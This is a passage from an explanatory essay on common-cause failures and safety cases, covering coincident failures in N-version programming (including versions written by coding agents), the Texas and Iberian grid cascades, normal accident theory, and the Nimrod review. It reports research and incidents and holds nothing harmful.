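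This condition is hard to meet. In the example above, suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method, though not necessarily the same 1 percent. If the two sets are identical, both versions fail on one input in 10,000. If the sets share half their inputs, both fail on one in 20,000, which is 50 times the rate for independent failures. The versions fail together less often than independent versions would only if less than a hundredth of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other.

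Littlewood thinks a negative covariance is unlikely in practice, but argues that forced diversity is still worth having because, other things being equal, two different methods do better than two versions from a single population. He extends the result to hardware. At the invented plant, a diesel generator and a gas turbine would have different mechanical weaknesses, which would lower the covariance, but it would stay positive as long as both were in the basement, where the flood could disable them together.

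### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Few companies could afford to pay 27 teams to write one program, but coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own, make extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. It used the original specification and definition of failure, and the same number of tests. The researchers combined five agent programs with 23 underlying models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

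Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed in a million cases, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Among the 146 pairs in different languages in which both versions failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The result was similar for pairs from different agent programs. A manager trying to force diversity would impose differences like these, but many versions still failed on the same inputs.

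Ron and colleagues trace the failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. Most came from two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three. When the points form an obtuse triangle, that circle is larger than necessary, so these versions sometimes wrongly reported that the points did not fit. This looks more like a mistake in geometry than a flaw in the specification. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and the alternatives gave different answers in borderline cases because comparisons had limited precision. The same limited precision caused the students' cosine fault in 1986.

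Voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions, the mean number of failures was 130.99, compared with 387.44 for a single version, and 11,844 groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The published totals are exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three that includes at least two of those 18 would fail on all 419, because the faulty versions form a majority, and there are 5,406 such groups. Nearly all the other groups never fail. Choosing three versions at random instead of one therefore raises the chance of seeing no failures only modestly, from 56 to 68 percent. Much of the fall in the mean number of failures comes from outvoting the single worst version. Without that version, the mean would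 have been about 173 for one version and 123 for three. If the versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed about 0.3 times in the million cases, about 400 times less often than it did.

Protection against one very bad version is still valuable, because acceptance tests may not catch it. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. Even the worst version had about a 12 percent chance of passing, and it did. None of the Codex versions that passed the acceptance tests failed in the main campaign, so any one of them alone did as well as the best groups of three. But a developer could not have known from the 200 tests which versions would turn out not to fail.

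The study used one specification and one program per configuration, and another run would probably change the counts. Ron and colleagues also list shared training data and related models as possible confounders. Both could also make deployed models err together on other tasks.

### What a safety case can claim from diversity

In both experiments, voting reduced failures on average, but by far less than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot claim that a pair of versions fails once in a million demands just because each version fails once in 1,000. The developer has to measure the failure rate of the combined system.

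Testing can show that software meets a modest reliability target. According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers tested the main protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England against a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which takes about 46,000 failure-free demands to support with 99 percent confidence. The target for flight control software is usually one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which by the same reasoning would take more than 500,000 years of failure-free testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently at such levels, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

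Diversity can still support a safety case as an extra precaution. The Airbus A320, A330 and A340 have diverse software, but their certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and the company considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. The restriction is a serious drawback because a wrong requirement affects every version.

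The case for diversity is stronger where disagreement between versions can trigger a safe response, as with the red signals at Gothenburg. The system then only has to detect that the versions differ, and it is in danger mainly when they make the same error at the same time. The safety case should therefore report a search for shared errors, as hardware designers search for common failure modes. That search can start with coincident failures, which Ron and colleagues suggest using to find ambiguous passages in a specification. The specification's writers could then correct those passages for every version at once.

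## How a shared failure becomes a cascade

A programming mistake shared by two versions of a program does not make a third version worse. But when parts share a load and some of them fail, the rest have to carry more, and a cascade can follow. In a common-cause cascade, a shared cause first disables several parts at once, and the failures then spread if the remaining parts have too little spare capacity and nobody has time to reduce the load.

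### Ten power lines

Suppose ten identical power lines share a load of 850 equally, so each carries 85. Each line can carry 100, and above that a protective switch disconnects ("trips") it. If one line trips, the other nine carry 850/9 = 94.4 each, which is within their limit. But if a storm brings down two lines at once, the other eight would have to carry 850/8 = 106.25 each, so they all trip and the network loses all ten lines.

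Grid operators commonly plan by the N-1 criterion, under which a network of N components must survive the loss of any one of them. This network passes, because an engineer who removes each line separately gets 94.4 every time. The ten tests do not show that losing a second line would make the network fail. The network is close to a cliff edge, a point beyond which a small increase in severity causes much more damage.

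If each of the ten lines carries *L*, the network survives *k* simultaneous losses when 10*L*/(10 − *k*) is at most 100, or

*L* ≤ 100 − 10*k*

The network can survive losing one line if each line carries a load of no more than 90, and losing two if each carries no more than 80. Reducing the load on each line from 85 to 80 would have saved the network in the storm, but it would have delivered about 6 percent less power.

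Time matters as much as capacity. Suppose that each line fails at random about once in 1,000 days, and that after any failure the operators need half an hour to cut the total load to 800, which eight lines can carry. Separate failures black out the network only if a second line fails within that half-hour, which happens about once in 1,500 years. If two of the lines share the same towers, and a tenth of each line's failures come from events that bring down both, the pair fails together about once in 27 years. The operators then have no time to cut the load, because both lines fail at the same moment.

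The N-1 rule has the same weakness in real grids, even though electricity does not divide equally among lines and lines tolerate brief overloads. Under the rule, planners consider the loss of one component at a time, but a storm can take out everything in its path. They can treat two lines on the same towers as a single loss only if they know what the lines share.

### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021 extreme cold struck Texas and neighbouring states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which are responsible for the reliability of the US grid, jointly investigated the resulting power outages. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), counts 1,045 generating units that shut down, lost output or failed to start. For more than two days, the Texas grid operator was short of 34,000 megawatts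 on average, nearly half of its record winter demand. To keep the grid from collapsing, it deliberately disconnected customers (load shedding). More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

The cold froze equipment at the power plants and cut their fuel supply by stopping gas wells and processing facilities. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), combined daily gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half. FERC lists 604 of the 1,045 affected units as gas-fired. A reliability calculation that treated these plants as independent would have left out the weather and fuel supply they shared.

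FERC and NERC found that load shedding, which was meant to protect the grid, then reduced its fuel supply by cutting power to gas facilities that supplied generating units. This feedback probably did much less damage than the cold, since gas production fell and recovered with the temperature. The Texas outages were therefore mainly a common-cause failure, made worse by a cascade. They also unfolded slowly enough for operators to disconnect part of the system and keep the rest running.

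The same cause had already produced blackouts in the same region. According to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event*, a freeze ten years earlier affected 4.4 million electricity customers over three days. FERC and NERC published their findings that August in the *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011). In a follow-up letter, FERC (2011) attributed most of the electric outages to weather-related mechanical problems such as frozen valves, water lines and sensing lines, the thin tubes that connect instruments to the equipment they measure. It added that carrying out the report's recommendations could significantly help prevent a recurrence. According to the report, as quoted in another FERC letter, no state, regional or reliability standard directly required generators to protect their plants against winter weather, so preparation depended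 on each company's choices.

The 2021 outages were between two and four and a half times as large as those of 2011, depending on the source. FERC and NERC put the unplanned loss of generation at 65,622 megawatts in 2021 and 14,702 in 2011. Earlier FERC slides, which evidently counted differently, give 61,800 and 29,700.

FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* quotes the investigators' finding that 81 percent of the freeze-related outages occurred at temperatures above the unit's stated design temperature. So most of these failures occurred in cold that the plants were, on paper, designed to withstand. A safety case that relied on those stated temperatures would have been wrong even with an accurate weather forecast.

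### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. A panel of 49 experts, set up by the European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E) and led by people from two unaffected grid companies, traced the collapse to rising voltage. As power plants in Spain disconnected, the lines became less loaded, which raised the voltage further, unlike in the ten-line example, where each failure overloads the remaining lines.

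The reason is reactive power, which moves back and forth between the supply and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Transmission lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that when large plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, they absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power. The voltage rose, and protective relays began to disconnect plants. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at its neighbours. The times and losses below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026)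 and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
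| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Only 24 seconds passed between the first large trip and the separation from France. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

The operators had helped to create these conditions half an hour earlier. When two episodes of oscillation passed through the grid, they followed an agreed protocol, reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. ENTSO-E judges that these measures damped the oscillations. The measures also left the lines more lightly loaded and the voltage higher. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had been low during the oscillations.

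The last safeguard was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the grid's frequency drops. It worked as designed, but Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* (2026) that disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants tripped. Engineers had designed load shedding for a shortage of generation, and it could not stop a cascade driven by voltage.

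Spain also had very little margin between the highest voltage its rules allowed and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 at times, but some power plants had to stay connected only up to 435, and some relays were set to trip at even lower voltages. When the Granada transformer tripped, the transmission line was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below the 435-kilovolt limit. But the relevant relays measure voltage inside the plants or their local networks, which can differ from the transmission voltage on the operators' screens.

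The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, defended its planning in *The SO presents its report* (2025), which attributes the blackout to a series of circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". This is true if every trip counts as a separate loss, but that count leaves out the fact that each trip made the next more likely. According to Albustami and Taha, the usual N-1 checks cover steady transmission voltages and line flows, but not the relay settings inside plants.

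Red Eléctrica also says it had assumed, as on any other day, that all power plants would follow the rules on voltage control. Several large conventional plants did not. The panel found that they supplied the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time and faced no financial penalty. The rest of the operator's calculations depended on this assumption, just as the rest of the invented plant's safety case depended on the five-metre river. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the plants, and the Spanish regulator has since opened proceedings against both sides. The panel declined to assign liability.

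Simulations support the panel's account of the mechanism. Albustami and Taha simulated the event with the largest predicted cascade in each of three test grids. These events tripped 11, 4 and 17 plants, but only 2, 0 and 1 when the plants could adjust their reactive power to the voltage. Albustami and Taha have not yet compared their method with field measurements.

The shared cause of the Iberian cascade was high voltage, which affected many plants that had the same inflexible control and little margin. The cascade did not begin with a single event that knocked out several plants, as a storm might.

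### Are some accidents inevitable?

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* offers a general reason to expect such events. His argument has four premises:

1. In a complex system, some small failures will combine in ways that nobody anticipated.
2. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before people can recover.
3. Added safeguards bring new parts and connections, and with them new interactions, so designers cannot simply add safety.
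4. Better management cannot solve the problem either, because complexity calls for operators who are free to improvise, and tight coupling calls for strict central control.

Perrow concludes that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident. That is a weak claim on its own, since it also holds for a simple dam with a small, constant chance of failing each year. An operator or regulator needs to know how often to expect serious accidents, and the theory gives no rate.

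Researchers at Berkeley challenged the fourth premise. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, that run dangerous operations with few serious accidents. Their staff follow strict procedures in routine work, but when the pace rises, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill, whatever their rank. These organisations also train constantly and encourage people to report their own mistakes. The studies show that one organisation can combine central control with improvisation. They are much weaker evidence that accidents are avoidable, since an organisation with a small annual risk of a serious accident can still have a good record over some years. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan found a long series of close calls in the history of US nuclear weapons, although no accidental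 detonation had occurred.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They point out that a carrier crew can wave off an approaching aircraft and let it try again, so landing operations have more slack than Perrow's worst cases. They also argue that both sides confuse reliability with safety, since an accident can happen while every component meets its specification, and a component can fail without danger. Spain's load shedding fits this criticism well. They answer the third premise by noting that redundancy is only one kind of safeguard, and that designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling.

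The evidence on that premise is mixed. Load shedding worsened the failures in both Texas and Spain, as Perrow would expect, but moving a power line to separate towers removes a connection and adds hardly any new interactions. Plants that respond to voltage are an intermediate case. They stopped most of the simulated cascades, but Bialek warns that the many control loops in modern solar and wind plants can interact harmfully, and he attributes the first oscillation on 28 April to a malfunction in one solar plant's controls. Whether a safeguard helps depends on what it connects, so designers have to examine each one separately.

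In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Hopkins argues that the theory's central terms are too vague to measure and that it explains very few accidents. He later questioned whether it explains even Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had also cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread the situation. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island before its accident eighteen months later. On this evidence, the industry could have seen the danger easily, even though the operators at Three Mile Island could not.

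Downer argues that accidents are inevitable for a different reason. In *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011), he argues that engineers' tests and models always rest on assumptions that they cannot check completely, so some well-founded beliefs about a design will prove false. He calls the accidents that result epistemic accidents. His main example is a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines that lost a large section of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. Designers had expected any crack in the skin to open a small flap and release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks at neighbouring rivets joined up. Such an accident needs neither complexity nor tight coupling, and redundant parts can fail together if their design relies on the same mistaken belief. However, US investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and regulators had ordered inspections of some of the riveted joints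 the year before.

Downer seems to offer the strongest argument that there are some accidents no safety case can exclude. But that argument does not justify counting a given accident among them without first searching the record.

### Cascades whose trigger was on record

Cold was a known hazard to the Texas power system before the failures of 2021. It had disabled power plants and gas supplies in the same region ten years earlier, and federal investigators had published the causes with recommendations. Nobody could have predicted which units would fail in 2021, or in what order, but preparing for the cold did not require knowing this.

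The Iberian blackout is a harder case. On its page *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E describes it as the first of its kind, and Maturana and Blackburn (2026), reporting for Euronews, quote a description of it as a "perfect storm of multiple factors". Bialek, however, says the voltage rise was not unexpected. Albustami and Taha argue that the blackout's minute-by-minute course would have been hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible.

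Evidence from before an accident deserves more weight than a list of weaknesses compiled afterward, which always looks damning. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the Spanish operator had identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants before the blackout and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Power Magazine reports that the panel found root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. Claims of more direct warnings remain in dispute. According to apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A*, the head of the power company Endesa told the Spanish Senate that his firm had asked Red Eléctrica for a meeting after an incident in early 2025, and that the operator had thought it unnecessary. The government maintains that there were no prior warnings of a blackout.

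The known weakness alone would have justified a test. In a simulated grid of 2,000 connection points under similar stress, Albustami and Taha's method flagged the fall in renewable output as dangerous before the cascade began. It also flagged 45 of the 73 other events they tried, and about a dozen of those 45 flags were false alarms. They built the method after the blackout, when they knew what to look for. But the relay settings, reactive power rules and switching times that such a test needs existed before the blackout, although the operator did not have all of them.

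## Why safety cases overlook shared causes

The Spanish grid operator lacked some of the relay settings needed to test for a voltage cascade. But people can leave a shared cause out of a safety case even when they have every relevant fact. At the invented plant, the people who wrote the safety case know where both generators are and still count them as separate.

### How a shared cause drops out

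Companies often divide a large analysis by component and give each component to a different team. At the invented plant, for example, an electrical team might check the generators while a building team checks the drainage pump that keeps the basement dry. The electrical team assumes a dry basement, and the building team assumes that the pump has electricity. During a grid failure, the pump gets its electricity from the generators, which need the pump to keep the basement dry. Each team's report can be correct under its own assumptions and still omit this mutual dependence.

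In zonal hazard analysis, a remedy from aviation, engineers choose a location instead of a system and ask how everything in it could affect everything else. AAPWG Paper 011, a British military paper, advises that an aircraft that has been modified or has been in service for a long time will probably need such an analysis of the whole airframe, even if its manufacturer followed the standard practice for newer designs.

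Analysts can also exclude a shared cause before the analysis starts, when they screen out hazards that seem too rare to study. Suppose they drop every hazard expected less than once in 100,000 years, then calculate that the remaining hazards would stop both generators once in a million years. If one of the dropped hazards is a flood that fills the basement and stops both generators once in 200,000 years, that flood would stop them five times as often as all the hazards in the calculation. A threshold that may be reasonable for a hazard that damages one generator is too high for a hazard that stops both.

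Safety cases can also overlook shared causes when each covers only one unit or site. If the operator built a second reactor beside the first, the safety case for each could list the same portable pump as its last resort. Each case would be sound if only one reactor needed the pump, but a flood would make both need it at once. Someone has to examine the two reactors together to notice that both cases rely on the same pump.

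Shared support systems are easy to leave out because they work in every test. The same control program may start both generators, but a diagram showing both generators may leave the program out. It may also leave out shared power, cooling and staff. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, lists problems that the country's safety executive has found in real safety cases, including implicit assumptions and major hazards that nobody identified and so nobody studied. The manual also repeats a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about diagrams that cite a hazard log as evidence for a single claim that all identified hazards are acceptably mitigated. The log's contents may be much less clear-cut than that claim.

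### Two arguments with one assumption

Several claims can also rest on one assumption or one body of test evidence. Suppose the operator gives two arguments that the river never rises above five metres. One uses 60 years of readings from a river gauge. The other uses a computer model of the river, which engineers adjusted to match the same readings. If the gauge reads too low in floods, both arguments fail.

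Say that each argument is 95 percent convincing, so that there is a 5 percent chance that it fails to support the claim, and that either argument alone would be enough. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Now suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points come from doubt about the gauge. If the gauge is wrong, both arguments fail. If it is right, which has a probability of 0.96, each fails for its own reasons with a probability of about 0.0104, which makes up the remaining point. The chance that both fail is

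0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 0.0401

or about 4 percent, which is 16 times the figure for independent arguments. This is the beta-factor calculation again, with arguments in place of pumps and a beta factor of 0.8.

| Arguments for the claim | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Two independent arguments | 0.25% |
| Two that rely on the gauge | 4.01% |
| Three that rely on the gauge | 4.0001% |
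| Two that rely on the gauge and one that does not | 0.20% |

A third argument based on the gauge reduces the doubt by almost nothing, while one based on a different source, such as flood deposits in the valley, reduces it twentyfold. A reviewer should therefore check what the arguments have in common before counting them.

Sharing an assumption is harmful here because either argument alone would be enough to support the claim. If the operator needed both to hold, sharing would reduce the total doubt from 9.75 percent for independent arguments to about 6 percent for the pair that shares the gauge, because fewer separate things could go wrong. If both arguments fail, the claim that the river will stay below five metres is unsupported, but it may still be true.

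### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire started in a compartment low in the aircraft, where fuel met a duct carrying very hot air. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the fuel most likely came from a valve further forward, which released it when a tank overflowed during refuelling. The fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage and entered the compartment through joints and seals. The valve and the duct were working as designed, and according to the manual it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had failed. An analyst who asked only how each part could fail might therefore have found nothing wrong,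 because the danger came from where the parts were located.

The aircraft's safety case made several wrong statements about the compartment. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

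| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detects and suppresses fires in the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| The duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

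On paper, a fire needed a rare leak, a duct that was hot at the time, and failures of both the insulation and the suppression system. Multiplying those probabilities would have given a tiny number, but the Nimrod did not have the barriers included in that calculation.

The safety case entirely omitted the path fuel could take from the forward valve to the hot duct, although earlier flights had shown that the valve could expel fuel during refuelling and that fuel on the outside could get back in further aft. BAE Systems listed a fire at the duct as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. According to the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", H73 among them. The project team later classed H73 as tolerable. At the inquest,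 the team's former leader testified that they had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher, Army Technology reported.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case essentially a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and saw their task as writing down what they already knew. BAE Systems concealed from its customer how many hazards it had left open. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that no one who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

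Three organisations had apparently checked the aircraft, but all three relied on the same assumption, so their agreement was little stronger as evidence than one organisation's opinion. The evidence for that assumption was also weaker than 30 years of flying suggests. British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the fleet flew much more intensively from the late 1990s. Much of the record of safe flying therefore came from aircraft that lacked this equipment and flew less intensively.

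Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is a strong counterfactual claim, but an engineer could have found the leaks, the path of the fuel and the missing suppression system. The argument for showing the paperwork to the people who knew the aircraft is stronger than the argument for better paperwork. The Military Aviation Authority thinks that those people, if involved, would have caught the error about when the duct was hot.

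### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson of MIT, co-author of the 27-version software experiment, thinks the method itself is the problem. She studied safety cases while advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a working paper that other researchers date to 2011. She summarised her objections in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014).

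Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting it. Whoever writes a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and has to find support for it. Leveson argues that this leads to incorrect safety cases and that reviewers have the same bias. Unless regulators can counteract it, she prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience, which require a company to carry out specified analyses instead of choosing its own argument.

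Her objection applies especially to shared causes. An author who wants to show that a generator is reliable can collect start-test results, maintenance records and the maker's data. No similar records build up on how two generators could stop together, so the author finds these causes only by trying to show that the system could fail.

There is little direct evidence for Leveson's charge. She writes that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, but gives no count in the thread. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, states that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Even if this is right, it does not show that other kinds of regulation do better. The Nimrod safety case fits Leveson's description, and Haddon-Cave listed "self-fulfilling" safety cases among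 a dozen common faults. But staff also approved Nimrod reports without reading them, which is a simpler problem than bias in weighing evidence.

Leveson also points out that civil aviation and SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, have excellent safety records without safety cases. In the same thread she warns that too many other factors affect accident rates to attribute them to a style of regulation, and that warning applies to her own examples too.

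Leveson also argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company does not select what to show the regulator. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, later asked in the thread why assessors in civil aerospace did not suffer badly from the bias if it was such a big problem. In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he wrote that he knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and that he saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached it. Another message said that safety cases might lead to more wrong approvals in the US oil industry, but objected to calling the reason confirmation bias.

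Leveson's argument about required processes is only partly convincing. A rule can make engineers look for a shared cause they would rather ignore, as the fire code written after Browns Ferry does for cable routes. But people choose what a rule covers, usually after an accident, and a new shared cause has no rule yet. Tracy White, an engineer in the same discussion, had seen companies with a prescriptive background argue that a system was safe because they had completed the required tasks, without explaining why those tasks were enough.

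Haddon-Cave supported safety cases but criticised how they were used. In his speech, he called them "invaluable" tools that had become dangerous in some fields. He wanted the armed forces to rename them "risk cases", write them in-house and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. Leveson draws a harsher conclusion from his report. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she identifies are similar to those he found. Haddon-Cave and Leveson mainly disagree about whether better practice can fix these problems.

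### Searching for defeaters

One proposed remedy is to require those who write a safety case to argue against it by identifying defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false or why the argument for it could fail. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, the geologist's evidence of a flood at six and a half metres rebuts the assumption that the river never rises above five. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without contradicting it. All the generator tests took place in a dry basement, which is an undercutting defeater because the tests don't show whether the generators would survive a flood.

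Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) build this search into the method in *Assurance 2.0*. They keep the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and ask authors to actively look for defeaters and record what they find. Authors can write counterclaims, which state the opposite of a claim, and countercases, which argue for the opposite at length. A countercase for the invented plant would try to show that both generators will stop. Its author would have to consider floods, fuel and the control program, which the original author had no reason to consider.

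Bloomfield and Rushby also want the reasoning to be mainly deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An author who multiplies the two generators' failure probabilities then has to state as a premise that the failures are independent, and a reviewer can ask for evidence.

To assess the evidence itself, they recommend confirmation measures, which rate how strongly an item of evidence supports a claim. A simple one divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The generators are equally likely to pass their monthly tests whether or not they can survive a flood, so for the claim that they can, the ratio is one, however many tests they pass.

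These techniques address the routes described above fairly directly, but a team can record only the defeaters someone thinks of. People who believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have filled in a list of defeaters as carelessly as they filled in the hazard log. The method would work better if the operator assigned the countercase to people with different knowledge, such as the crews who knew the duct was hot in flight.

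Software may help with parts of the work. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using language models to generate defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes an automated reasoning engine that checks cases written under Assurance 2.0. A logic engine can check the statements people give it, but it cannot detect a shared cause they leave out, such as equipment housed in the same basement.

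### What independent review requires

An independent reviewer should be able to catch what the author of a safety case missed, but the Nimrod had an independent reviewer in name only. A former railway inspector had already described a similar problem at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. In testimony quoted by Haddon-Cave, the inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

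Even a diligent reviewer may overlook the same dependences as the author because, as with diverse software, engineers with the same training probably find the same dependences hard to see. A reviewer who receives only the finished argument is at a further disadvantage because the boundary and the list of hazards are already fixed.

Reviewing safety cases also requires enough skilled staff. Leveson reports that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 highly trained staff for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. A European regulator also told her that systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted probabilistic arguments that the systems met their targets. When she asked how they could tell whether the probabilities were reasonable, he had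 no answer. This is only one anecdote, but a regulator in that position could not notice that an analyst had multiplied the failure probabilities of two machines in the same room as if the failures were independent.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody has shown whether safety cases make systems more or less safe than the alternatives do. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, though all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They found that the main review of the subject relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports of successful projects, they found, were little more than detailed anecdotes. They regard confirmation bias as a credible objection, but reject the complaint that engineers write safety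 cases only at the end of development.

A fair comparison would be difficult because few safety cases are public, companies cannot easily share their data, and no manager will pay to develop the same railway signalling system twice under two kinds of regulation. Habli and colleagues therefore recommend studying how safety cases change what engineers do and comparing rival explanations, including some in which safety cases have a harmful effect.

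Attempts to quantify confidence have the same gap. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. The techniques' proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or historical study. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. The percentages in the river example help compare arguments that share an assumption with arguments that do not, but an operator should not present such figures in a safety case as measurements.

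Smaller questions are easier to test. In the 2014 thread, Andrew Rae, then at York, asked what kinds of error reviewers are good or bad at finding, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and whether telling them beforehand that a system is probably safe makes them worse at it. He suggested that people on opposite sides of the dispute design the experiments together. To test how well reviewers find shared causes, they could hide a shared fuel tank or a false assumption of independence in a realistic safety case and give it to three groups of engineers. One group would review it in the usual way, one would follow a checklist of required analyses, and one would write a countercase. The number of engineers in each group who found the flaw would be better evidence than either side has offered so far.

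## How a design basis is set

A reviewer who notices that both of the invented plant's generators are in the basement may still accept the five-metre flood wall, because its height appears in the safety case as an assumption. Engineers usually set such a figure in one of two ways. With a deterministic method, they take the largest event on record, or the largest they find credible, and add a margin. With a probabilistic method, they estimate how often events of each size occur and choose the size that matches a target frequency. Japanese engineers have published detailed guidance on both methods for tsunamis.

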